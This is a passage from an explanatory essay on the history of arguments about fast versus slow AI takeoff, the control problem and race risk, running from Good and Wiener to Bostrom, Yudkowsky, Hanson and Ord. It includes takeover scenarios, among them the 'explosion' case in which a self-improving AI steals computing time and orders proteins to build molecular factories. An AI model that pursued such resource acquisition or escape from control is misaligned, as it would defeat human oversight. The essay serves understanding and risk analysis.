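# Fast and Slow AI Takeoff, Control and Race Risk: The Early Arguments and What AI Developers Did with Them

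## What do takeoff, control and strategic risk mean?

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Since the 1960s, people have argued about how long that period would last, whether anyone could keep control of the resulting systems, and what effects a race to build them would have. For most of that time, only a small group of mathematicians, philosophers and bloggers took part, and few of them built AI systems for a living. Some founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic read their work before starting their companies. Others in the industry dismissed the discussion.

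Most writers say a takeoff starts at human-level AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do roughly the range of intellectual work a person can. It ends at superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at nearly all such work.

### Timelines, speed and continuity

A timeline is a forecast of how long some level of AI, usually AGI, will take to arrive. Takeoff speed is a separate matter, since its clock starts only when AGI exists. The dates in this grid are made up, but they show how the two can come apart:

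| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **AGI soon** | AGI in 2030, superintelligence a week later | AGI in 2030, superintelligence in 2050 |
| **AGI late** | AGI in 2080, superintelligence a week later | AGI in 2080, superintelligence in 2100 |

Someone in the bottom left corner expects decades to prepare for AGI and then almost no time to react, while someone in the top right expects AGI almost immediately, with twenty years to get used to it afterwards.

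OpenAI used the same grid in 2023. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that many people at the company considered short timelines with a slow takeoff the safest combination. Part of the reasoning was that takeoff might be faster if AGI arrives later, because more unused computing power may have built up for it to exploit at once. People in the field call this buildup an overhang.

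Writers on AI takeoff have used "slow" for very different lengths of time. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, sorted takeoffs by length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 6*, part of a reading-group guide to the book, a slow takeoff in his sense lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, two researchers also at Oxford, counted a takeoff of months as fast and one of years or decades as slow. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano argued for a "slow takeoff" that would take only a few years, an idea he tied to how quickly the world economy doubles. Bostrom would have called that moderate, and most people outside the field would call it alarmingly fast.

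The end points of a takeoff are also loosely defined. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence, finds both "AGI" and "superintelligence" too vague to time a takeoff by, and proposes watching physical technology instead. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, would fit into one calendar year if AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who improve batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. On the fast view, AI would first improve itself for some months with little visible from outside, then produce centuries' worth of technology in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the feedback loop also has to run through factories and hardware, so the change is more gradual and outsiders notice it earlier, but the world still becomes unrecognizable within years. Cotra suspects that most people who are unworried about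 AI hold neither view and expect automated research to speed progress up modestly or merely keep growth going, which amounts to no takeoff.

Whether a takeoff is fast is also a separate question from whether it is continuous. Progress is continuous if each system is only somewhat better than the one before, and discontinuous if ability jumps. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares fast, continuous progress to Mount Everest, because each point on its face is about as high as the point a millimetre away, yet the mountain is still steep. The comparison describes a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, who estimated that it would take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within another year. Cotra and Piper allow even less time in *Continuous doesn't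 mean slow*. They argue that a lab whose AI could fully replace its employees could multiply its workforce 100,000 times over, and that if those workers did AI research, they might produce vastly superhuman systems in under a year.

A gradual takeoff could finish sooner than a sudden one, as the LessWrong writer Raemon argues in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. If AI helps to build better AI from early on, the work goes faster throughout, whereas a sudden takeoff tends to mean that nobody applied AI seriously to AI development until near the end. Raemon prefers the terms "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", and worries that officials who hear "slow takeoff" will conclude that AGI is a long way off. The worry is reasonable, but "slow" and "fast" are still in common use.

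Christiano thought the disagreement was mostly about what happens before powerful AGI exists. In a companion post, *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he expected weaker systems to have already transformed the world by the time AGI arrived. His opponents, as he understood them, pictured a world much like that of 2018, except that somebody was about to gain the power to dominate it. Two people can therefore agree about how quickly AGI would improve itself and still disagree about whether anyone would have warning before it arrived.

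### Control and strategic risk

The control problem is how to keep a system more capable than its makers acting as they intend. The makers have to give it the right goals, which researchers now call alignment, and be able to notice and intervene if they got the goals wrong. Norbert Wiener connected the two in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), where he wrote that if a machine acts too fast for people to interfere once it has started, they "had better be quite sure" that its purpose is the one they really want. The early writers were asking whether people could direct a much smarter system at all. In the 2020s, "AI control" also became the name of a narrower engineering field concerned with monitoring and restricting models that might be working against their users.

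Strategic risk comes from the people and institutions around the technology. Even a system that does exactly what its owners want could be a disaster for everyone else if it gave them what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one project to dominate the world. The hope of winning such a lead, or the fear of losing to someone who has it, could also push rivals to rush and skimp on safety, which would make the control problem worse.

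Takeoff speed matters for control mainly because it determines how many chances people have to correct their mistakes. If AI improves over ten years, developers can put a system into use, find its faults and fix them before a much stronger successor arrives. If takeoff lasts a week, the design that exists on the first day has to be right. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought a slow takeoff would also help in other ways. Researchers would know what kind of system they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable, and public concern might lead to hundreds of times as much work as people had done before. Those multipliers are guesses, but increases of some size are plausible. The practical advice that followed was that safety researchers should concentrate on fast takeoffs, since few other people would have time to help in that case, while anyone able to influence events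 should push for a slow one.

The speed of takeoff also determines how far one project can pull ahead. Suppose the leader reaches AGI six months before its nearest rival. If takeoff lasts ten years, the leader is about a twentieth of the way through when the rival reaches AGI, but if it lasts one week, the leader finished twenty-five weeks earlier. Cotra argues that if a six-month lead in AI becomes a centuries-long lead in weapons, the country that has it can probably impose its will on everyone else.

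A slow takeoff can still be dangerous. Extra chances to fix faults help only with faults that people can see, and a developer under commercial pressure may fix those and leave the rest. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* judges a slow takeoff more likely to end well overall, but not unambiguously safer, because AI would already have caused massive economic and social change before superhuman systems appeared. More organizations would probably have powerful models, too. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an outside attempt to make the best case for OpenAI's view, concedes this drawback.

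### The early writers

In a 1951 talk, shortly after the first electronic computers ran, Alan Turing said that once machines began to think, they would soon outstrip people, and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. He spent only a few lines on the idea.

Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. By 1960 he could point to checkers programs that learned from past games and could beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. To Wiener this disproved the idea that a machine can only put out what someone has put in. His main concern was speed. A machine need not be more intelligent than people to escape their control, because it may finish its task long before they understand what it is doing. The worry about control is therefore older than the argument for a takeoff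 and does not depend on it.

That argument came from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. In an early version, Good (1962) thought the main problem was perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Building a machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then be mostly a matter of expense, and a "baby Newton" would cost only a little more. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. An "explosive development in science" would follow.

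The most quoted version of the argument is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. It would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. It doesn't specify how long each round of design would take, so the same reasoning allows a fast takeoff, with rounds that take an afternoon, or a slow one, with rounds that take ten years. Later writers have mostly argued about how fast the process would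 be.

In *The coming technological singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea a popular name and predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. It is a little unclear who deserves credit for the concept. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* credits Good. Vinge noted that the mathematician John von Neumann had used the word "singularity" earlier, but thought von Neumann probably meant ordinary technical progress.

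In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI who was then about twenty, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. At first he wanted to bring about superintelligence as soon as possible, but within a few years he was mostly worried that it would destroy everything people value. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an overview by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, begins with Good's paper and describes the institute's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

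Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended, brought these arguments to a much larger audience in 2014. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one. *Superintelligence 6* called this one of the book's most controversial conclusions and did not accept it. Christiano, who worked at OpenAI at the time, published the best-known case for a gradual takeoff in February 2018. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as taking over that side of the debate from the economist Robin Hanson. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

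From the 1990s on, most of these people knew one another. Bostrom, Hanson and Yudkowsky all wrote to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped to improve the human body and mind through technology, and Yudkowsky later ran his own list, SL4. In 2006 Hanson and Yudkowsky began writing on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors in reasoning, and in 2008 they argued there at length about takeoff. They debated it again in person at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. After years of trying to interest people in the subject with little success, Yudkowsky had turned to writing about the basics of reasoning so that readers could follow the harder arguments. In 2009 that work moved to a new site, LessWrong. The Singularity Summits, conferences that the institute held from 2006 to 2012, brought the same people together with scientists and investors.

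Very few people took part in the early debate. Six people wrote the institute's overview, including two staff members and three visiting fellows. Wiener had published in *Science* and Good in a scholarly series on computing, but much of the later work appeared as blog posts, with objections in the comments. This made the debate quick and open, but it also meant that few working AI researchers checked the arguments or had much reason to know they existed.

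The companies at issue are frontier developers, those that train the most capable general AI models of their time:

- DeepMind, 2010 (part of Google since 2014)
- Facebook's AI research lab, 2013 (now part of Meta)
- OpenAI, 2015
- Anthropic, 2021
- xAI, 2023
- DeepSeek, 2023

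## Why did some early writers expect a fast takeoff?

Good's argument left open how long each round of machine design would take and whether the gains would shrink from one round to the next. The writers who expected a fast takeoff thought the rounds would be short and the gains would not shrink. Yudkowsky made this case in his 2008 debate with Hanson, and at greater length in a 2013 technical report. Bostrom presented it more systematically in chapter 4 of *Superintelligence*.

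### Recursion

People have used inventions to make further inventions for thousands of years. But Yudkowsky (2013) pointed out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that they could not use the gains from farming or science to give themselves larger brains, faster neurons or better low-level mental machinery. An AI might make all three kinds of improvement, because it could rewrite its own software and run on more or faster hardware. Human knowledge had compounded even without such improvements, so Yudkowsky expected the ability of an AI that could make them to grow much more steeply.

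How steeply an AI's ability rises depends on what Yudkowsky called returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra ability to think the AI gains by using some of its thinking to improve itself. If the returns are poor, each round adds less than the one before and improvement peters out, while good returns make each round add more. According to LessWrong's summary of the December 2008 post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, if you turn such a process on itself you should "either see it flatline, or FOOM", "foom" being the debaters' word for a sudden runaway. Yudkowsky thought progress at anything like a human pace was very unlikely, presumably because the returns would have to stay close to a balance point between these outcomes. The world economy is a counterexample, since it has grown roughly exponentially for many decades without stalling or exploding.

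By 2013 he was treating that middle course as one of three possibilities:

- **Fizzle.** Many computing problems need exponentially more power for each fixed gain in performance. If AI research is like that, a million artificial copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only a little more than one, and life would go on much as before.
- **Combustion.** AI gradually takes over more of the world's intellectual work, and the economy comes to double every month to a year. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
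- **Explosion.** One system finds ways to improve itself that don't require new chip factories, such as rewriting its code or buying or stealing time on other computers. By the time these run out, it is clever enough to design proteins, order them from laboratories by email and build molecular factories with them.

The protein story is the most speculative part, and the argument about growth doesn't need it.

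Yudkowsky also expected at least one sudden jump. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) he described an insight as a piece of knowledge that makes a range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. He expected an AI that could do AI theory, rather than just tinker with its code, to start having insights about minds like its own. Hanson objected that Douglas Engelbart's team, which invented the computer mouse while building tools to help it build better tools, never came close to taking over the world. Yudkowsky replied in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, that the difference was "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes its input. A better mouse saves a programmer some time but doesn't change the programmer's brain.

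### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom wrote the same idea as a fraction:

**rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance**

Optimization power is the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much effort a given improvement takes. The equation is close to a definition, and Bostrom called it qualitative until someone says how to measure its terms. It is still useful because it divides the question of takeoff speed into how much effort will go into improving the system and how hard the system will be to improve.

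At first, people supply nearly all the effort. As the system improves, it may reach what Bostrom called the crossover, after which its own work contributes more to its improvement than everyone else's does. Suppose for simplicity that it then supplies all the effort, and that its effort is equal to its intelligence, *I*. What happens next depends on recalcitrance, *R*. In each case below, *k* is a constant:

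- If recalcitrance is constant, *R* = *k*, then d*I*/d*t* = *I*/*k*. The smarter the system is, the faster it improves, and the result is exponential growth.
- If recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, *R* = *kI*, then d*I*/d*t* = *I*/*kI* = 1/*k*. A system that is twice as smart faces a problem that is twice as hard, so it improves by the same amount every year. Growth is linear.
- If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, *R* = *k*/*I*, then d*I*/d*t* = *I*²/*k*. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, and intelligence grows without limit in a finite time.

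Here is how long each case takes if the first doubling always takes a year:

| Recalcitrance | Twofold | Fourfold | Eightfold | Thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in step | 1 year | 3 years | 7 years | 999 years |
| Constant | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | about 10 years |
| Falls | 1 year | 18 months | 21 months | just under 2 years |

In the bottom row, the doublings take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, so infinitely many doublings would take 24 months in total. The formula would stop applying to a real system before then, when the system ran into physical limits or something else the formula leaves out, so the system would not become infinitely intelligent.

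Bostrom worked through the case where recalcitrance is constant and a more elaborate version of the case where it falls. In the second, people put constant effort into a system and its ability doubles every 18 months, about the historical pace of computing. Since the same effort produces larger and larger gains, recalcitrance must be falling as ability rises. If this continues up to the crossover, where the system's own effort equals everyone else's, the next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18. Ability has grown a thousandfold 17.9 months after the crossover, and the curve becomes vertical at 18 months.

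The example's weak point is its assumption that human effort stayed constant. Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power per dollar, has taken more and more labour to sustain, as Toby Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If effort had also doubled every 18 months, the same history would imply constant recalcitrance, and the example would give ordinary exponential growth. Bostrom offered these cases only as illustrations. His claim was that the feedback after the crossover would tend strongly to make takeoff faster than it would otherwise be, which is hard to dispute. He also thought exponential growth could be very fast, with doubling times of seconds in some scenarios.

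### The modern version

There is no agreed unit of intelligence, so recalcitrance is hard to measure. More recent writers often measure software quality instead, which is roughly how much useful AI work a fixed amount of computing hardware can do. Let *r* be the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If doubling research effort doubles software quality, *r* is 1, and if it quadruples software quality, *r* is 2. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* calls *r* the "returns to R&D".

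Now suppose that AI does all the research, the stock of hardware stays the same, and the amount of research done each month is proportional to software quality. The time each doubling takes follows in three steps:

1. To double software quality, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the one before.
2. The software is now twice as good, so research goes twice as fast.
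3. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) / 2, or **2^(1/*r* − 1)**, times as long as the last.

When *r* = 2, this factor is about 0.71. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes about 8.5, the third 6 and the fourth a little over 4. The total time stays under about 41 months, however many doublings there are. When *r* = 0.7, the factor is about 1.35, so each doubling takes about a third longer than the last, and the first three take about 12, 16 and 22 months. When *r* = 1, every doubling takes 12 months. Ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold improvement, would take a little over three years at *r* = 2, ten years at *r* = 1 and about 53 years at *r* = 0.7.

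The two versions are consistent. An *r* of 1 corresponds to constant recalcitrance, and an *r* of 0.5 gives the linear growth in the top row of the table. The bottom row shows faster growth than any finite *r* would produce, because the factor approaches one half as *r* increases but never reaches it. Bostrom's illustration of runaway growth therefore assumed much faster growth than an explosion requires, since any *r* above 1 is enough.

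That threshold determines whether progress speeds up or slows down after full automation, but not how fast it is at the start. If the first doubling took one month instead of twelve, software would improve 32-fold in about ten months even at *r* = 0.7, which most people would call fast. The formula also assumes that only research labour is in short supply, but researchers need computing time for experiments too. The evidence on *r* is disputed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns, while *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* calls the existing data flawed.

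### The nuclear pile

Yudkowsky illustrated the idea of a threshold with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team produced in a pile of uranium and graphite at the University of Chicago in December 1942. Such a reaction dies away if *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes, is below 1, and grows if *k* is above 1. Each layer of bricks raised *k* a little, and Fermi calculated that it would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. The team added the 57th with neutron-absorbing rods in place, then slowly pulled the last rod out. Several times the radiation rose and levelled off. After one more pull of twelve inches, it doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

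At that point *k* was 1.0006. A pile with a *k* of 0.9994 would have looked almost identical but would not have sustained a chain reaction. Anyone who had assumed that 57 layers would behave roughly like 56 could have been in danger. By analogy, steady work on AI might produce steady, unremarkable gains for years, until a small further improvement raised the returns on self-improvement enough for the process to sustain itself.

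The pile is good evidence that smooth inputs can produce an abrupt change in behaviour, but it gives no reason to think that AI research has such a threshold near human level. Yudkowsky said in a footnote that he was not arguing by analogy. He had also pointed out in 2008 that uranium atoms split in the same way every time, whereas an AI cannot make the same improvement to the same code twice. A commenter on *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* raised the more serious objection that Fermi could predict what the 57th layer would do because he had a precise theory of neutrons, while Yudkowsky had no comparable theory of minds. Yudkowsky conceded much the same in 2013, when he hoped only to answer rougher questions, such as whether a self-improving AI could pass the threshold at all.

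About 0.6% of the pile's neutrons came out late, from the breakdown of fission products, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. The wait for these neutrons stretched the doubling time to two minutes. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the reaction rate would have doubled every tenth of a second. The delay matters for takeoff speed because it shows that a process past its threshold can still grow slowly enough for someone to stop it, if each cycle takes long enough.

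Ord centres his analysis on this delay, which he calls the generation time. The equations above treat improvement as continuous, but AI improves in steps, since somebody or something has to design, train and test each new system. If every step takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many steps fit into any period, so growth cannot become infinite in a finite time, however much each step adds. For that to happen, the time per step would have to shrink towards zero quickly enough. Ord takes an early example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers running on the computers they were improving. If the first doubling of computer speed took two years, the researchers would then think twice as fast and finish the next in one year, then the next in six months, so infinitely many doublings would take only four years in total.

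Real steps are unlikely to shrink like that. According to Ord, replacing the machines that print the finest computer chips takes decades, improving a model's main training run takes months, and rewriting the software around a model can take seconds. The quick loops account for only a small part of AI improvement, so they would probably run out of improvements while the slow ones were still going. Ord thinks a likelier pattern is accelerating growth as AI replaces human researchers, then a very fast but steady exponential, then a plateau. The graph would then not end in a vertical line, but that is little comfort, because even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

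### Overhangs

The equations show that a takeoff would be fast if AI were easy to improve once it reached human level. Several of Bostrom's reasons for thinking it would be easy depend on overhangs, which can consist of knowledge or design ideas as well as unused computing power.

A *hardware overhang* exists if there is already enough computing power to run many copies of the new system, or to run it much faster. Bostrom calculated that if the first human-level program ran on a personal computer, a million dollars would buy thousands of times as much hardware for it. Custom chips might add another factor of ten or a hundred.

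A *content overhang* is a stock of knowledge that a system hasn't absorbed yet. Bostrom's example began with TextRunner, a University of Washington program that extracted facts from 500 million web pages. He imagined a distant descendant of it that understood text as well as a ten-year-old but read at the speed of a machine. Its speed might roughly make up for its ignorance, leaving it about as capable as a person overall. Within a few weeks it would have read and mastered the Library of Congress, making it at least weakly superintelligent. Bostrom thought an *algorithm overhang*, a supply of ready-made design improvements, was possible but less likely.

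The jump comes from a sudden ability to use resources that already exist, so it doesn't require an AI to do any research on itself. OpenAI's later preference for short timelines rested partly on this argument as applied to hardware.

*Superintelligence 6*, by Katja Grace, finds the case for low recalcitrance weak, largely because overhangs provide only one-off gains and developers would probably have used them up earlier. Once a system has read the library, it cannot get the same benefit by reading it again. Developers with a machine that reads extremely fast would have little reason to wait until it reached human level before showing it the internet. If extra hardware was cheap and helpful, they would have bought that too. One commenter replied that a weaker system might not be able to read at all until someone found a missing idea, but admitted that the argument would then depend on that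 idea.

Grace has turned out to be largely right about content. Developers trained large language models on much of the public web while the models were still far below human ability in most respects, and the models improved through that training. The hardware argument still holds in a different form. Training a large model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so a company that has just finished training one usually owns enough hardware to run a great many copies. Bostrom had recognized that the first human-level AI might need an expensive supercomputer, which would be harder to scale up a thousandfold than a personal computer.

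The objection that overhangs are one-off also doesn't rule out a fast takeoff. A single large gain can't sustain growth, but it might carry a system to the crossover, where feedback could take over. Whether the gain is large enough depends on how far away the crossover is, which we can't work out from the overhang argument alone.

Bostrom had three further arguments about algorithms. First, one missing insight might hold AI back for years, and a system might leap past human level as soon as somebody finds it. Second, a system's general reasoning component might improve unnoticed for a long time because a set of specialized tricks still gives better answers. Performance would suddenly start to climb once the general component overtook the tricks. Third, people might fail to notice progress among systems that all seem stupid to them. Grace observed that the second and third arguments explain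 how people could mistake easy progress for hard progress, not why progress would be easy. The first could apply to any technology, and in her view breakthroughs on that scale are rare. I would give the arguments no more weight than she does as evidence of speed, but they do suggest that a takeoff could arrive with little warning.

### Einstein, apes and larger brains

The third argument came from Yudkowsky. He argued that on a scale of intelligence that includes mice and chimpanzees, a village idiot and Einstein are almost at the same point, though people tend to picture them at opposite ends. An AI could spend a long time moving past the mouse and the chimpanzee, seeming simply dumb because it could not speak fluently or write scientific papers, and then cross the whole human range in a month or so. Bostrom thought it would almost certainly be harder to build a machine as smart as the village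 idiot than to make that machine much smarter than any human.

The argument is a useful warning against assuming that AI progress will naturally stop in the human range. But how small the gap between an idiot and Einstein looks depends on the unit of measurement, and different reasonable units can give different answers. Ord gives the example of chess, where computer players have improved roughly linearly on the usual Elo rating scale. Elo is logarithmic, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. The drawing of mouse, chimpanzee, idiot and Einstein assumes the spacing it is supposed to demonstrate. Even if the gap is small, AI would cross it quickly only if each step were no harder than the earlier ones.

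Yudkowsky tried to support that assumption with evolution. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their genetic material by his figure and separated only a few million years ago, yet only humans have science and cities. He guessed that better models of other minds led to better models of one's own, then to language, then to politics, which rewarded people for outwitting each other. This did not require natural selection to speed up. Nor did the path from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* need ten times as much evolution as the one from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as it might have if intelligence became exponentially harder to improve.

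In Bostrom's terms, this is an argument that recalcitrance did not rise sharply between apes and humans, and it works only if optimization power stayed about the same. A commenter on *AI Go Foom*, a later discussion of the debate, singled out that assumption for scrutiny. If selection for intelligence was getting stronger, steady or even accelerating progress could have hidden rising difficulty. The 2013 report allows for this. Yudkowsky's announcement of it, *New report*, says that selection pressures were probably increasing over the course of human evolution. He still thought that sharply diminishing returns would have left a different record. Human evolution is also a single case, as he acknowledged, and the process was very different from engineering, so at most it suggests that there was no major barrier to greater intelligence between chimpanzees and humans.

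Machine intelligence could reach a limit just above the human level. *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage's (2015) review of Bostrom's book, quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suggested that exponentially growing complexity might limit machine intelligence at about the same point as human intelligence. That could explain why whales and elephants, whose brains are bigger than ours, are not superintelligent. If so, machines would know more than we do without being much smarter.

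In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), Kaj Sotala considered the related objection that extra intelligence may soon stop helping because the world is so hard to predict. He cited a forecasting tournament in which the best amateurs predicted events 300 days ahead as accurately as other participants predicted them 100 days ahead. Ordinary people are therefore probably not close to the limit of forecasting ability, and there is no obvious reason why the best forecasters should be either. Sotala concluded that a takeoff within days or weeks remained plausible. The tournament supports the claim that machines could forecast better than people, but it provides little information about how quickly they could reach that level.

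### When would AI do most of the work?

Bostrom also argued that a fast takeoff could happen even if recalcitrance stayed constant or rose slightly, provided enough effort went into improving the system. A machine near human level would attract more money and researchers, which would push it towards the crossover, the point where the system contributes most of the effort to improve itself. After that, its own effort would grow as it became more capable.

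Grace thought this was the weakest part of the chapter. She agreed that interest would increase, but many technologies attract interest without coming to produce most of their own inputs. More money doesn't reliably bring faster progress, either. Government funding for renewable energy rose steeply around the time of the 1979 oil crisis, but she found surprisingly little response in the measures of technical progress.

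Grace used Google to illustrate the crossover. Suppose the company makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its employees spend 0.5% of their working time searching. They save 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives 0.05% faster. This feedback loop is too small to notice. To approach the crossover, Google would have to improve nearly everything its employees did. A project also depends on chips, electricity and many other things that the rest of the world makes. Grace concluded that Bostrom had not given enough reason to expect a fast takeoff, but she did not conclude that one was impossible.

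AI that could replace researchers is a better candidate than a search engine, because it would affect almost all of their working time rather than 0.5% of it. Later writers have therefore narrowed the claim. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, improves chip designs, and builds more chips. The software loop has the shortest delays and will probably be the first to run without people, while the chip production loop has to wait for new factories. An AI could pass the crossover in software and still depend on the rest of the world for its hardware and electricity.

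## Why did others expect a gradual one?

Most critics of the fast-takeoff argument also expected AI to change the world very quickly. Hanson thought machine intelligence would cut the doubling time of the world economy to between a week and a month. He disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about whether one project could leave everyone else behind. In their 2008 debate, he gave a less than 1% chance that a single AI, written by programmers rather than copied from a human brain, would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He thought Yudkowsky's estimate was over 10%.

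### Past jumps in growth

Hanson based his forecast on the long history of growth, which he saw as steady apart from a few abrupt changes to a faster rate. In Hanson and Yudkowsky, he counts perhaps four: the arrival of animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans 2 million years ago, farming 10,000 years ago and industry 200 years ago. He thought from their spacing that another might be overdue, and he expected it to take a few years at most. An economy that doubled every month afterwards would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. This takeoff is gradual only in that the whole economy speeds up together. Four events are a small sample to extrapolate from, and Hanson gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that the pattern would not continue.

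Hanson's case against a single winner depended on how widely earlier gains had spread. The first living things seem to have eliminated every rival form of life, but the first farmers and industrialists gained much less of an advantage over their neighbours. He attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily. He also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead. Rivals who can see each other's work copy it, and firms that buy parts from one another share the gains, since the winner's suppliers profit too. The leader's margin is also smaller when quality depends on many small design choices instead of a few crucial ones.

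Yudkowsky accepted the list but doubted that AI projects would share much. Engelbart could show the mouse to fellow scientists because they wanted roughly what he wanted, but AI teams with different values, each hoping to succeed first, have more reason to keep their work secret.

### Many small insights

Hanson used Engelbart to test the idea of a self-improving team. He asked readers to imagine a venture capitalist reading the business plan of a company called UberTool. The company would use its tools to improve its tools, keep the improvements to itself, and emerge only when its costs were low enough to take over most industries. Hanson asked what could persuade the investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

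Engelbart's group was the nearest real case Hanson knew of. Engelbart set out his plan in 1962, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals a working system with a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. As far as Hanson could tell, the tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped them much, because a good tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

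He expected the same of minds. Programmers would need a few big insights and many small ones to write an intelligent machine, and most insights help with only a narrow range of problems. If that is right, no single team is likely to find most of them, and a team that trades with others should do better than one that works in secret.

Yudkowsky again answered that none of these tools had changed the human brain. He therefore thought past growth rates were a poor guide to a machine that could redesign itself, and the only event he would compare it to in size was the start of life. He also defended making predictions without precedents. Someone might predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people, but knowing how the poison disrupts the junction between nerve and muscle would help them predict even the first death.

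Hanson answered that thousands of researchers had spent decades testing the concepts of growth economics, while Yudkowsky's concepts were his own and had not been tested this way. He also proposed comparing past increases in growth. If changes to the thinking process matter most, the arrival of humans should have raised growth far more than farming or industry did, yet the three increases look similar in size. The comparison is fair, but the evidence on the earliest increase is thin, and Hanson admitted that he didn't know enough about the first humans to comment. After Hanson and another commenter pointed him to research on where discoveries come from, Yudkowsky retracted his claim that economists do not ask that question.

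### Copying and selling

Hanson guessed that the first human-level machines would be emulations, software copies of scanned human brains, and that they were two to six decades away. He thought the project that made them would start selling them once they cost well under a human wage, because the revenue would be irresistible even though selling might help rivals copy the design.

Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, replied that the project could put its emulations to work on designing better emulations. Let *s* be the research the project has accumulated, *h* its hardware, and *e* the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

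**d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e***

and *e* rises as *s* does. On a small stock of hardware, each improvement adds only a few researchers, and the growing difficulty of the work may cancel the gain. On a large stock, the same improvement adds a great many, and progress can run away.

Hanson called this a basic economic confusion. A project that keeps an emulated researcher for itself gives up the rent it could have charged, so it has no advantage over an outsider who pays that rent. This is correct once emulations are on the market, but not if the project keeps them secret, because outsiders then have nothing to rent. Yudkowsky added that many software companies sell a service and keep the code private. Most frontier developers have since done this with their strongest models.

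Yudkowsky also remarked that "any sufficiently slow FOOM is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity". Hanson agreed and concluded that most runaway growth may need no special precautions, so anyone worried about a particular case has to explain why it is an exception.

### People working with software

Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had a different reason to doubt that a machine would suddenly surpass everyone. In May and June 2011 he argued by phone and email with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, about the Singularity Institute's work, which Tallinn thought was valuable. They published the exchange as *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was also on the call.

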